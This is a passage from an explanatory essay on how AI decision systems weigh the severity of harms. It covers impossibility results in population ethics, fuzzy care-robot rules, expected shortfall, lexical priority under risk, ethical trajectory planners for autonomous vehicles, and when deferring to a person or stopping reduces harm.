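- D: 1,001,000 people, all at level 3

B is at least as good as A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living. C is at least as good as B, if equality matters and the million is large enough. D is better than C, because everyone is better off. So D is better than A. But many people think that some population with excellent lives, such as A, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, such as D. Any ranking of outcomes must violate at least one of these four judgements.

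Eckersley proposes that the system should represent doubt about the ranking. It could use a partial order, in which it ranks some pairs of outcomes and treats others as impossible to compare. He proves that the system must leave at least two comparisons open to escape the contradiction. If it were unsure only about A and D, the other three judgements would still imply that D is better.

Alternatively, the system could give each comparison a probability, such as 70 per cent that one outcome is better. Any consistent ranking must contradict at least one of the four judgements in the cycle, so their probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one judgement has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being wrong. For a cycle of k judgements, that chance is at least 1/k. The system can then take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a wide enough margin, and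 otherwise ask a person.

One objection is that a dispatcher never chooses how many people will exist. Eckersley replies that the conflicts come from pursuing several goods that don't reduce to one another, and that total welfare, average welfare and the avoidance of suffering are only the best-studied examples. He points to similar results about fairness, and argues that the same tensions arise when software allocates doctors' time or assesses defendants. He also says that the theorems apply to official measures such as the value of a statistical life and the quality-adjusted life year. He conjectures, but does not prove, that these conflicts extend to most competing objectives. Norcross's chain does have the same form as the proof, however, for someone who accepts every step but still insists that no number of headaches outweighs a death.

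Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions in order to keep a complete ranking. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a ranking into a powerful system while there is so little agreement about which conclusion to accept. But his proposal leaves open what the system should do when the ranking is uncertain. He lists doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option and treating the options as equal, and admits that none is ideal. The dispatch software must still send its only crew somewhere, so doubt about the ranking is most useful where someone has time to resolve it.

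### Weights from experts

Designers can get weights from experts, as Dyoub and Lisi (2025) do in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*. They design rules for a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses her medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again at once.

It receives two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the patient's health condition and one for her mental state. Here severity describes how ill she is, which affects the harm of missing a dose but is not the same thing. Fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, turns the scores into words. An illness scored at 6 might count as medium to degree 0.7 and high to degree 0.3, so a small change in the score does not suddenly change its category. Written rules then convert the words into a level of risk to her health:

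| Severity of illness | Good mental state | Average mental state | Bad mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

At low risk the robot accepts the refusal, at medium risk it tries again later, and at high risk it tries again immediately. A nurse can read this table and object to an entry, which she could hardly do with a neural network.

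Dyoub and Lisi compared the robot's rules with a reference model that domain experts had helped to build. The model included the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which the rules had omitted. Dyoub and Lisi added them to the rules and ran two numerical checks. In the first, the illness was severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental state was bad to degree 0.8. The program multiplies the lower figure by 0.9, the confidence assigned to the rule, which gives 0.72 for high risk. The experts required more than 0.7, so the result passed.

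The second check required more than 0.7 for trying again later, but the program reached only 0.64. Under the paper's formula, it should also have multiplied by 0.8, the confidence in a second rule, which gives 0.51, even further below the threshold. Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the model still has errors to correct. They had not yet built the full decision system or tried the robot with patients. The program calculates only the risk of physical harm, so its inputs don't include the severity of overriding a competent adult's decision.

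*ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025) makes the severity of consequences a category in an ontology, a structured vocabulary that software can reason with. Its example is a doctor who prescribes thirty opioid tablets to a teenager after dental surgery, against policy but with good intentions. The drug relieves the pain, but the patient becomes addicted. A rule multiplies scores for the consequence's severity, utility and duration, then adds scores for the doctor's intention and for the principles upheld and violated. The total is below zero, so the program classifies the prescription as morally wrong.

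The verdict is reasonable, but the formula needs care. If an addiction scores 3 for severity, −2 for utility and 3 for duration, the product is −18, and a good intention worth 2 barely matters. If its duration scored 1, the product would be −6. As written, the rule also seems to assess one consequence at a time, so it doesn't weigh the pain relief against the addiction. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are hard to assign and that comparing the available actions is easier than rating one alone. They also warn that their rule for morally grey actions requires an exact balance of good and bad, which may exclude cases where one slightly outweighs the other.

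### Weights from surveys and decided cases

Surveys can draw on more people than a panel of experts, but the results depend on the question. Researchers can ask what people would pay to avoid a danger, how much worse life would be with an injury, or how many injuries to other people are as bad as one death. The payment question gives more weight to people with more money, unless officials apply one average to everyone. The question about living with an injury concerns the respondent's own life, and only the third question is directly about trading one person's harm against another's. The American injury weights combine results from the first two kinds of research.

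A third source is past decisions. Alcaraz and colleagues start from the view, shared by many philosophers, that each reason for or against an action has a weight, and the right action is the one with the greatest balance of reasons in its favour. For a utilitarian, the reasons are the action's consequences, weighted by severity. Other facts can change the weights.

In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it, and your hungry niece is looking at it. The promise and your own pleasure each weigh 2 in favour of eating it, a total of 4. Your niece's hunger weighs 3 and her pleasure 2 in favour of giving it to her. But she stole a toy earlier, which weighs 3 against, so the total for giving is 2 and you should eat the cake. Then your mother releases you from the promise, so its weight drops to 0, and your niece sincerely regrets the theft, so its weight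 drops from 3 to 1. Now eating scores 2 and giving scores 4.

To learn the weights, the program uses ten candidate sets, with each weight between 0 and 5, and counts how many training cases each set decides correctly. It keeps the better sets, mixes parts of others, makes random changes and repeats this for 100 generations. Alcaraz and colleagues used 500 artificial cases instead of human decisions, generating them from weights they had chosen and then hidden from the program. They trained the program on 200 cases and tested it on the other 300.

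With 50 considerations, the program was right about 90 per cent of the time, and with 100 it stayed above 80 per cent. The tests also covered four formulas for how facts modify weights, and a program that assumed the wrong formula still scored between 92 and 96 per cent. Average accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even when each training case had a 40 per cent chance of having its correct answer replaced at random.

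This robustness made Alcaraz and colleagues suspect that the program's accuracy did not depend entirely on the weights. When they gave every consideration the same weight, 2.5, the program was still right in 62 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the formula. Knowing which facts count for and against each action was enough to settle most cases. They attribute 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to the learned weights, but the difference between their results with learned weights and with equal weights is 22 to 28 points.

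The experiments show that the program can recover weights when they exist and someone has already listed the relevant reasons correctly, but they cannot show that doctors' or judges' decisions follow such weights. The range of weights is also narrow for grave matters, because with one decimal place the largest is 50 times the smallest positive weight, whereas a death officially counts as much as 333 minor injuries. Modifying facts could widen the range, though.

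Decided cases also cover a limited range, however many a designer collects. If a hospital has always put one life ahead of up to eight serious injuries, its record shows only that a death weighs more than eight such injuries. A weight of 9, a weight of 9,000 and lexical priority all fit that record. In the case of the coach with ten injured passengers, a weight of 9 would put the passengers ahead of one life and the other two would not, but the record contains no precedent for that choice.

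### Do language models rate severity as people do?

A language model that decides from verbal instructions uses the severity weights it learned in training, so researchers have to compare its ratings with people's. In 2023, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, rate how ethical or unethical the behaviour was in 464 short scenarios from earlier psychology studies. The correlation with people's average ratings was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

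That is good evidence that the model could distinguish serious wrongs from trivial ones, at least in scenarios that may have been in its training data. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could use the ratings as weights. Suppose a model rates the six official levels, from minor injury to death, as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Its ratings correlate at 0.93 with the official fractions. But on its scale six minor injuries are as bad as one death, while under the official fractions it takes 333.

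Choices between outcomes are a better test because they show how much of one outcome a system would trade for another. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then calculated the values that best explained the choices. The choices of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, implied that a life in some countries was worth several times as much as a life in the United States. A scale that rated only the kind of harm would not have shown this difference.

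To check how a model used in a hospital or a car weighs the severity of harms, testers could give people and the model the same trade-off questions, covering harms from bruises to deaths, and compare how many lesser harms each treats as equal to a greater one. They would also have to vary the wording and the number of victims. If the model rated ten serious injuries as worse than one death in one phrasing and as less bad in another, its ratios would not be usable, even if their average matched the public's.

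## How should severity be combined with probability?

A hospital is choosing between two programs that set drug doses. The steady program causes 1 unit of harm in every use. The erratic program causes 100 units in one use out of every 100 and none in the rest. Both average 1 unit per use, so expected harm, which also underlies the c/H rule for when to stop, gives no reason to prefer either. But in the worst 5 per cent of uses, the steady program still averages 1 unit while the erratic program averages 20, because one in five of those uses causes 100 units and the rest cause none.

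Expected shortfall is the financial term for the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. If the severity scale is right, it is hard to explain why the hospital should care about this average. A harm of 100 units is by definition as bad as a hundred harms of 1 unit, so giving it extra weight counts its severity twice. A designer who thinks harm is worse when one patient bears it all could score that harm higher than 100.

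A better reason for caution is that a short test reveals little about a rare harm. Fifty uses can't show whether the erratic program does its harm once in 100 uses or once in 50, and the second rate would double its average harm per use.

Minimising expected shortfall alone can lead a designer to choose a program that does far more harm on average. A program that did 19 units of harm every time would have a lower shortfall than the erratic program, 19 compared with 20, but would do 19 times as much harm on average. A designer can avoid this by minimising the average harm plus some multiple of the shortfall. The designer would then choose the 19-unit program only if the multiple were above 18.

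The result also depends on how many rare, severe outcomes the designer includes. The table adds a third program, which does 10,000 units of harm once in 10,000 uses.

| Program | Average | Worst 5% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit every time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 units once in 100 uses | 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 units once in 10,000 uses | 1 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |

When a harm is less probable than the tail as a whole, averaging over the tail dilutes its severity, as the ordinary average does. A designer worried about one-in-10,000 accidents has to use a much smaller tail, which takes many more cases to estimate.

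The designer must also decide what counts as a case. In a run of 10,000 uses, the erratic program will do its harm about 100 times, and in the worst 5 per cent of such runs, the average is about 120 times. If the hospital treats each run as one case, the erratic program's shortfall is about 12,000 units and the steady program's is 10,000. The erratic program's shortfall is therefore about a fifth larger when each run is a case, compared with 20 times as large when each use is a case.

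### Expected moral shortfall

In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) apply this idea to ethical scores. They score each action from severity, utility and other factors, much as they did in *ApplE*, and a negative score (EJ) again means that the action is wrong. Expected moral shortfall is meant to measure how bad the worst-scoring cases are. They add it to the quantity that a neural network minimises in training, so that the network will avoid the gravest wrongs even if this makes it somewhat less accurate.

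They start from a standard formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. If L is the harm and q is the share of cases in the tail, expected shortfall is the lowest value, over all numbers t, of

t + (1/q) × average of max(L − t, 0).

For the erratic program with q at 5 per cent, t = 0 gives 20 × (0.01 × 100) = 20. t = 50 gives 50 + 20 × (0.01 × 50) = 60, and t = −10 gives 210. The minimum over all t is 20, which matches the shortfall calculated directly.

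The version for ethical scores is the lowest value, over τ, of

τ + (1/(1 − θ)) × average of max(τ − EJ, 0).

Because low scores are now the bad ones, the first τ should have a minus sign. Without it, the formula has no minimum, since reducing τ always reduces the first term and never increases the second. If the designer sets a lower bound on τ, the minimum is always at that bound. Elsewhere in the paper, τ is a threshold that depends on the context. If τ is fixed in that way, there is nothing to minimise, and the formula penalises scores below the threshold, which could be useful but isn't expected shortfall.

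The paper describes θ as the share of worst cases, so 0.05 should mean the worst 5 per cent. But the standard formula with a factor of 1/(1 − θ) would average the worst 95 per cent when θ is 0.05. The factor is also undefined when θ is 1, yet the paper reports results for that setting. The scores come from applicants' records, and the formula has no term for the network's own predictions, so the network cannot change the result and adding it would not affect training. The code that produced the results presumably differs from the printed formula.

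Aijaz and colleagues tested the method on 770 university applications, a dataset they had partly augmented to balance it, and on 32,582 loan applications. They compared the method with an ordinary network and with a rule that overrode the network's decision whenever the ethical score disagreed.

| Method | Accuracy, admissions | Accuracy, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.30% | 91.94% |
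| Expected moral shortfall, θ = 0.05 | 97.38% | 91.03% |
| Expected moral shortfall, θ = 0.08 | 94.11% | 89.01% |
| Expected moral shortfall, θ = 1.0 | 58.16% | 79.46% |
| Network with overriding | 57.86% | 69.46% |

These figures appear to measure agreement with the original decisions, since overriding lowers them so much. If so, a high figure means that the moral term changed few decisions, and it does not show whether those changes were improvements. The researchers expect overriding to give the most ethical results but did not measure this separately.

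The researchers also created a second set of labels to represent moral decisions. An applicant's new label was "accept" if her ethical score reached the threshold and "reject" if it did not. Because the method uses the same score, a network that matched these labels perfectly would only have learned the researchers' formula. For an independent test, people who had not seen the formula would need to judge at least a sample of the applications.

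The severity figures are hand-chosen proxies. For loans, the severity of a refusal is the amount requested divided by the applicant's income. Someone who earns $20,000 and needs $5,000 for an operation scores 0.25. Someone who earns $60,000 and wants $30,000 for a new kitchen scores 0.5, so refusing the kitchen loan counts as twice as severe. The formula includes the loan's purpose separately, as part of utility, but multiplies it by the size of the loan, which again favours the kitchen. A high ratio of loan to income also suggests that the repayments could ruin the borrower, so the same number could measure the severity of approving the loan.

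For admissions, the severity of a rejection rises with the applicant's test scores and grades, although a strong applicant is more likely to have other offers. Aijaz and colleagues accept that others might choose different proxies for severity, and say that ethicists would need to set them for real use.

### Lexical priority when outcomes are uncertain

Expected shortfall still lets enough small harms outweigh a grave one. Lexical priority forbids this, but it is hard to apply when the grave harm is only possible. For example, someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person still has to judge actions with a tiny risk of killing one (*Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Critics argue that lexical priorities inevitably lead to unacceptable decisions in such cases. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, replies that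 defenders can give satisfactory guidance if they borrow overlooked tools from decision theory. They have to solve the problems of permissiveness, tiny probabilities and agglomeration.

If a designer represents lexical priority by making a death infinitely bad, the theory becomes too permissive. Suppose a surgeon can choose between an operation with a 90 per cent chance of killing the patient and one with a 1 per cent chance. Any fraction of infinity is infinite, so both operations have the same expected harm and the theory permits either. The designer can fix this by giving each option two scores, one for expected deaths and one for expected lesser harms, and using the second only to break ties in the first. The surgeon must then choose the operation with the 1 per cent risk.

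With two scores, however, even the smallest added risk of death outweighs everything else. Suppose sending an ambulance to collect a patient with a broken leg has a 0.0001 chance of killing someone on the way, while leaving the patient at home kills nobody. The theory then forbids sending the ambulance. Treating any probability of death below a limit, such as 0.001, as zero would allow the ambulance to go, but this does not help when both options exceed the limit. If one operation has a 1 per cent risk of death and leaves the patient paralysed, and another has a 1.0001 per cent risk and cures her completely, the theory still requires the first.

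Agglomeration is the problem of many acceptable risks adding up to an unacceptable one. If the ambulance makes 1,000 independent trips, the probability of at least one death is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent. Every trip passes the limit of 0.001, but a plan to make all 1,000 would fail it by a factor of 95.

The most direct way to defend Lee-Stronach's conclusion here is to apply the limit to the whole plan, so that each of the 1,000 trips could carry a risk of no more than about one in a million. But then somebody has to decide which trips count as one plan. A limit on all the trips that a country's ambulances will ever make would forbid ambulances altogether.

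Another option is to limit the total risk to each person. If the 1,000 trips endanger 1,000 different people, each of them faces a 0.01 per cent risk. If the trips all pass the same crossing guard and she is the only person in danger, she faces a 9.5 per cent risk. This difference seems morally important, although the expected number of deaths is the same. To apply such a limit, the ambulance service would have to keep track of who has already borne a risk.

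Philosophers have not settled on one defence of lexical priority. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2017) defends a similar position using orthodox expected utility theory, which most people would expect to count against it. *Morality, Uncertainty*, a later paper by Lee-Stronach, distinguishes several types of theory with absolute constraints and proves possibility and impossibility results about them. A designer therefore can't assume that a defence of one kind of constraint will work for another.

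### A driving planner with a limit on risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine a limit with ordinary weighing below it. At each time step, their planner does the following:

1. It generates many possible paths for the car and calculates the risk that each path poses to every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four validity levels.
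3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step, then starts again.

The calculation of risk begins with the physics of a collision. If road users A and B have masses m and speeds v, and α is the angle between their directions, A's speed changes by

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

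The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other, and the fraction makes the change in speed larger for the lighter party. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 90 kg cyclist. The car's speed changes by 90/1,590 × 50, or about 3 km/h, and the cyclist's by 1,500/1,590 × 50, or about 47 km/h.

The planner converts this change into harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the formula

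H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

The constant c₁ sets how steeply harm rises with the change in speed, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected road users such as cyclists. With invented values of c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.1 and c_area = 0, the harm to the cyclist is 0.43 and the harm to the people in the car is 0.009. If the car were travelling at 30 km/h, the harm to the cyclist would be about 0.10.

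The researchers derive H from the probability that a collision causes at least a serious injury, level 3 or above on a medical scale. They explicitly decline to decide whether death or a lifelong injury is worse. They also exclude property damage and personal characteristics such as age, gender and quality of life.

This avoids having to decide how many injuries equal a death, but it makes the planner's measure of severity coarse. With the same invented constants, a speed change of 80 km/h gives a harm of 0.95 and one of 120 km/h gives 0.999. These values are almost equal because both crashes would very probably cause at least a serious injury, although the second is much more likely to kill.

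The planner multiplies H by the probability of a collision to get the risk. It calculates that probability from a neural network's predictions of where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. It uses the highest risk at any moment along a path instead of adding up the risks at every moment, because the chances of hitting a cyclist now and hitting the same cyclist a tenth of a second later are not independent.

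### The maximum acceptable risk

The planner sorts paths into four validity levels. From lowest to highest, these are paths the car physically cannot follow, paths with a predicted collision, paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths. The ranking is lexical, so the planner never chooses a path from a lower level when a higher one contains any, even if the lower path is faster or more comfortable. For example, if overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the risk limit and staying behind them doesn't, the car stays behind.

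If every available path exceeds the limit, the planner still selects one, ignoring speed and comfort and minimising only the cost of risk. Nashed and colleagues' planner, by contrast, returns no decision when no option is acceptable.

The planner still counts risks below the limit against a path, which gives lower-risk paths an advantage. But agglomeration is still a problem because the planner applies the limit to each manoeuvre, not to a whole journey or a year of driving. A car could therefore make 1,000 permitted manoeuvres whose combined risk nobody would have approved.

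Geisslinger and colleagues argue that society should set the limit, and they do not propose a number. They suggest the present safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect people to demand considerably more from a machine. A follow-up paper, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (Geisslinger, Trauth and colleagues, 2023), recommends weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve new medicines. The limit would then depend on what the vehicle is for, so an ambulance might be allowed a riskier overtaking manoeuvre than a delivery van.

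### Sharing out the remaining risk

For valid paths, the total cost is the sum of the costs of risk, discomfort and lost time. The cost of risk combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

The weights w set the importance of each principle. The final J_B in the preprint is a misprint for J_R, as the accompanying text makes clear. As printed, the two J_B terms would cancel, and total risk would play no part in the decision.

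J_B is the average risk to everyone involved, which a utilitarian would minimise. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so minimising it favours equality. J_M protects the worst-off by taking the greatest harm anyone could suffer, regardless of probability, and raising it to a power γ of at least 1. The researchers use γ to compensate for ignoring probability, since harm H is never more than 1 and a larger γ therefore makes the term smaller.

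The choice of γ can determine which path a car takes. In a hypothetical example, the car can pass a cyclist closely, or pass wide and risk hitting an oncoming car. All the weights are 1, and nobody bears special responsibility.

| | Pass close | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's passengers | 0 | 0.006 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 0.006 |
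| Average risk, J_B | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Inequality, J_E | 0.0133 | 0.0013 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Cost of risk with γ = 2 | 0.180 | 0.258 |
| Cost of risk with γ = 10 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

The average risk is the same whether the car passes the cyclist close or wide. Passing wide shares the risk much more equally, but it could lead to a head-on collision, which would do more harm than hitting the cyclist. When γ is 2, the term for the greatest possible harm dominates and the car passes close. When γ is 10, that term almost disappears and the car passes wide. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.01 would rule out the close pass before the planner calculated any cost.

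The equality principle can also favour a path that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose one path exposes two people to risks of 0.01 and 0.03, and another exposes both to 0.03, with the same greatest possible harm. The second path raises the average risk from 0.02 to 0.03 but reduces the difference between the two people from 0.02 to 0. With equal weights, the sum of the average and the difference falls from 0.04 to 0.03, so the planner chooses the path that puts the safer person at greater risk. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer can avoid this problem here by giving the difference less than half the weight of the average.

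J_R reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them. The planner assigns each road user a responsibility r, from 0 to just below 1, and adds up r times that person's risk. Breaking a traffic rule raises a person's r, and so does driving too close to the vehicle ahead to stop in time. Motor vehicles always get at least a small r because their mass endangers others. The researchers argue that this is fair and discourages pedestrians from stepping into the road in the knowledge that the car will stop. They concede that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

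As printed, J_R needs another correction, because J_B divides the total risk by the number of road users and J_R does not. With three road users, J_B counts a third of each person's risk. If one of them has an r of 0.5, J_R subtracts half of her risk. Her risk then has a net weight of −1/6, and the planner would lower its cost function by putting her in more danger. The researchers intend the opposite, so J_R should presumably also be divided by the number of road users.

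All of these calculations use the car's own information. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that an automated vehicle must consider the risk from each road user's perspective. A car may use its exact planned path to calculate that a narrow gap is safe, but the cyclist beside it doesn't know that path and may swerve.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The ethical planner weighted its principles equally. A selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner ignored risk.

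Both risk-aware planners reduced risk for every group, measured by each group's 100 highest risks. The ethical planner exposed its own passengers to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. In the accidents that occurred in the simulations, however, the two planners did similar amounts of harm to people outside the car. The researchers attribute this discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They did not test the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users never reacted to the car.

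The planner's open-source code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, takes about 48 hours to evaluate all 2,000 scenarios in ten parallel threads with a graphics processor. That is more than 14 minutes of processing per scenario, but it includes running the simulation and saving detailed logs, so it doesn't show how fast the planner would be in a car.

Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, reran the planner on 2,000 scenarios and compared it with their own variant, which adds a penalty for total risk and changes the network that predicts where other road users will go.

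| | Original planner | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| Harm to the car's occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to everyone else | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Of which, to vulnerable road users | 3.11 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19 per cent, but harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users rose by 11 per cent, an increase that the total alone would not reveal. Wei and Wang suggest that the variant may give too much weight to total risk. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because they also changed the prediction network. With so few accidents, the increase might also be due to chance.

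### Learning from rare, severe events

A system that learns by trial and error seldom encounters the severe situations that matter most. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) found that the ethical cost was close to zero for most of their agent's training, with occasional spikes. If the agent learned equally from every experience, it would learn almost nothing from the spikes.

Their agent, EthicAR, uses constrained reinforcement learning to maximize reward while keeping its total ethical cost below a limit. The cost comes from Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula and from their principles of average risk, equality and protection of the worst-off. During training, the penalty for ethical cost rises while the agent exceeds the limit.

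The ordinary reward reflects severity poorly. Reaching the destination earns 25 points, hitting a vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, the same as driving off the road. An agent trained on this reward alone has no incentive to leave the road to avoid a pedestrian, so the separate ethical cost has to provide one.

To learn from rare events, EthicAR stores its past experiences and replays the ones it predicted badly more often. Suppose it has 1,000 experiences, with a prediction error of 5 for one near-collision and 0.01 for each of the others. If it chose at random, it would replay the near-collision once in 1,000 draws. If it chooses in proportion to the error, the probability is

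5 / (5 + 999 × 0.01) = 0.33,

or one draw in three. The program then gives each replay of the near-collision less weight, to correct for choosing it so often, much as importance sampling does for a planner. It also adjusts how far the choice depends on errors about reward and how far on errors about ethical cost, so that neither can dominate completely.

Li and Okhrin trained the agents on 1,300 scenarios recorded in American cities and tested them on 75 others. The table gives the average risk to other road users. A lower cost limit is stricter. The standard agent had neither a limit nor an ethical cost.

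| Agent | Cost limit 0.6 | Cost limit 0.75 | Cost limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| EthicAR without prioritised replay | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| EthicAR | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

With the strictest limit, EthicAR reduced the risk to others by 82 per cent compared with the standard agent, and by 57 per cent compared with the version that lacked prioritised replay. Without replay, tightening the limit raised the risk. EthicAR also reduced the risk to its own passengers, from 0.082 to 0.029. But when the researchers trained the agents to protect only their own passengers, with a limit of 0.75, the risk to others was higher with replay (0.157) than without it (0.128).

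These figures are more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether one is safe enough, because they are not probabilities of serious injury. For a possible collision, the program calculates how likely the other road user is to be farther from the predicted position than the car is. This number rises as the two get closer, but it is not the probability that they will collide. EthicAR also trained on the measure that the researchers used to score it, which gave it an advantage over the standard agent.

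Time to collision, which assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction, is a somewhat more independent measure. Li and Okhrin looked for moments when it was below two seconds and the risk to others was above 0.25. EthicAR had three isolated instances, far fewer than the standard agent. In one scenario, both agents approached a cyclist from behind on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard agent tried to squeeze past, while EthicAR stayed behind.

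The tests assumed that the car perceived everyone around it accurately. The researchers had no model to predict the paths of pedestrians and cyclists, so they calculated risk from the paths these people actually took, with some random error added. The sample is also small for a study of rare events. Even if EthicAR had caused no serious accident in the 75 scenarios, a tester could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it would cause one in fewer than about 4 per cent of similar situations.

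## When stopping or handing over to a person helps

A system that should not decide a case by itself can pass it to a person or use a safe default, an action, such as stopping, that its designers chose for situations it cannot handle. All three camps accept some use of these remedies but disagree about how much they solve. People who think machines should not make critical decisions already want a person to make them, an explicit planner can call for help when it finds no acceptable policy, and an agent with limited resources can ask someone who knows more.

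Deferral reduces expected harm when

(machine's error rate − person's error rate) × severity of an error > cost of delay.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the person in 1 per cent, and each error does 100 units of harm. Handing over a case prevents 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit of harm on average, so it is worthwhile only if the delay does less than 1 unit of harm. The harm from delay includes the loss of whatever else the person would have done with her time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the general condition that consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

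If the person and the machine are wrong equally often, the left side of the rule is zero, and deferring to the person does not reduce harm, however serious the decision. People may still want a human to decide for other reasons, such as accountability. If the person's mistakes differ in severity from the machine's, the designer has to compare expected harms instead of error rates.

The rule works best when the system applies it to each kind of case separately. In this invented example, the machine and the person have the same overall error rates as before:

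| Cases | Share of all cases | Machine's error rate | Person's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Unusual | 10% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 1% |

Handing over an unusual case prevents (0.155 − 0.028) × 100 = 12.7 units of harm. If the delay causes 2 units, handing over is still better for these cases, although the overall error rates suggest that the machine should never defer. If the machine keeps the routine cases and hands over the unusual ones, the combined error rate is 0.73 per cent, lower than the machine or the person could achieve alone.

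### How the obstacles weaken deferral

The machine can get this result only if it recognises unusual cases, and it does so with the same world model that may be wrong. If it mistakes an unusual case for a routine one, it will estimate its chance of error at 0.5 per cent instead of 15.5 and won't hand the case over. If it recognises only half of the unusual cases, the combined error rate rises to about 1.4 per cent, which is higher than the person's own rate of 1 per cent. Cruise's software recorded a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one, so a rule that deferred only when the software was unsure might not have prevented the dragging.

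A system that must act quickly may not be able to give a person enough time to decide. Conitzer argues that a self-driving car that suddenly meets an accident gains little by returning control to an occupant who has not been following the traffic. Suppose the occupant makes the wrong choice 1 per cent of the time with ten seconds to look around, but 30 per cent of the time with one second. A car with a 2 per cent error rate should then hand over control if the occupant would have ten seconds, but keep it if she would have only one. At 20 metres a second, the car travels 200 metres in ten seconds, so it must predict that far ahead that it will need help. The problem also arises in hospitals, though less suddenly. Conitzer notes that overworked doctors may be too busy or too tired to study a treatment that a machine proposes.

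A system that misjudges severity refers the wrong cases. Suppose a triage program's error rate is 1 percentage point higher than a nurse's, and a case is worth her attention only if referring it prevents more than 1 unit of harm on average. An error about chest pain does 1,000 units of harm and an error about a sprained ankle does 5. Referring the chest pain therefore prevents 10 units on average and referring the ankle prevents 0.05, so she should see only the chest pain. If the program instead rates the chest pain error at 50 units and the ankle error at 200, it will send her the ankle and decide about the chest pain itself. She can't correct the mistake, because she never sees the patient with chest pain.

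### When stopping is dangerous

If nobody is available to take over, the system needs a default action. Stopping is a good default for many machines, but a car that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train, and one that stops just beyond a motorway bend may be hit by a lorry. If a hundred cars lose their data connection at the same time and all stop, they could block the ambulances in a whole district, even if each car stopped somewhere safe for its own passengers.

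In medicine, stopping can mean withdrawing a treatment. Some intensive care patients need a continuous drug infusion to keep up their blood pressure, which can fall dangerously within minutes if the pump stops. Pausing an insulin pump can protect a diabetic whose blood sugar is too low, but leaving it off for many hours may make her seriously ill.

Suppose the software that controls a blood-pressure pump receives a reading that makes no sense. Stopping the pump has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, while continuing the last dose until a nurse arrives has a 1 per cent chance of doing the same harm. The expected harms are 20 units and 1 unit, so the pump should continue the last dose and sound an alarm. But if the last dose was a mistake, continuing it could be worse than stopping. Choosing a default therefore requires at least a rough world model, because no single action is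 safe in every state. Designers can rely on a rougher model if they choose moderate defaults, such as slowing down, and keep a person close enough to respond quickly.

### Judges with and without a risk score

Applying the rule also requires knowing the person's error rate, which may change when she sees the machine's recommendation. To find out whether a person and a machine do better together, researchers have to compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two combined.

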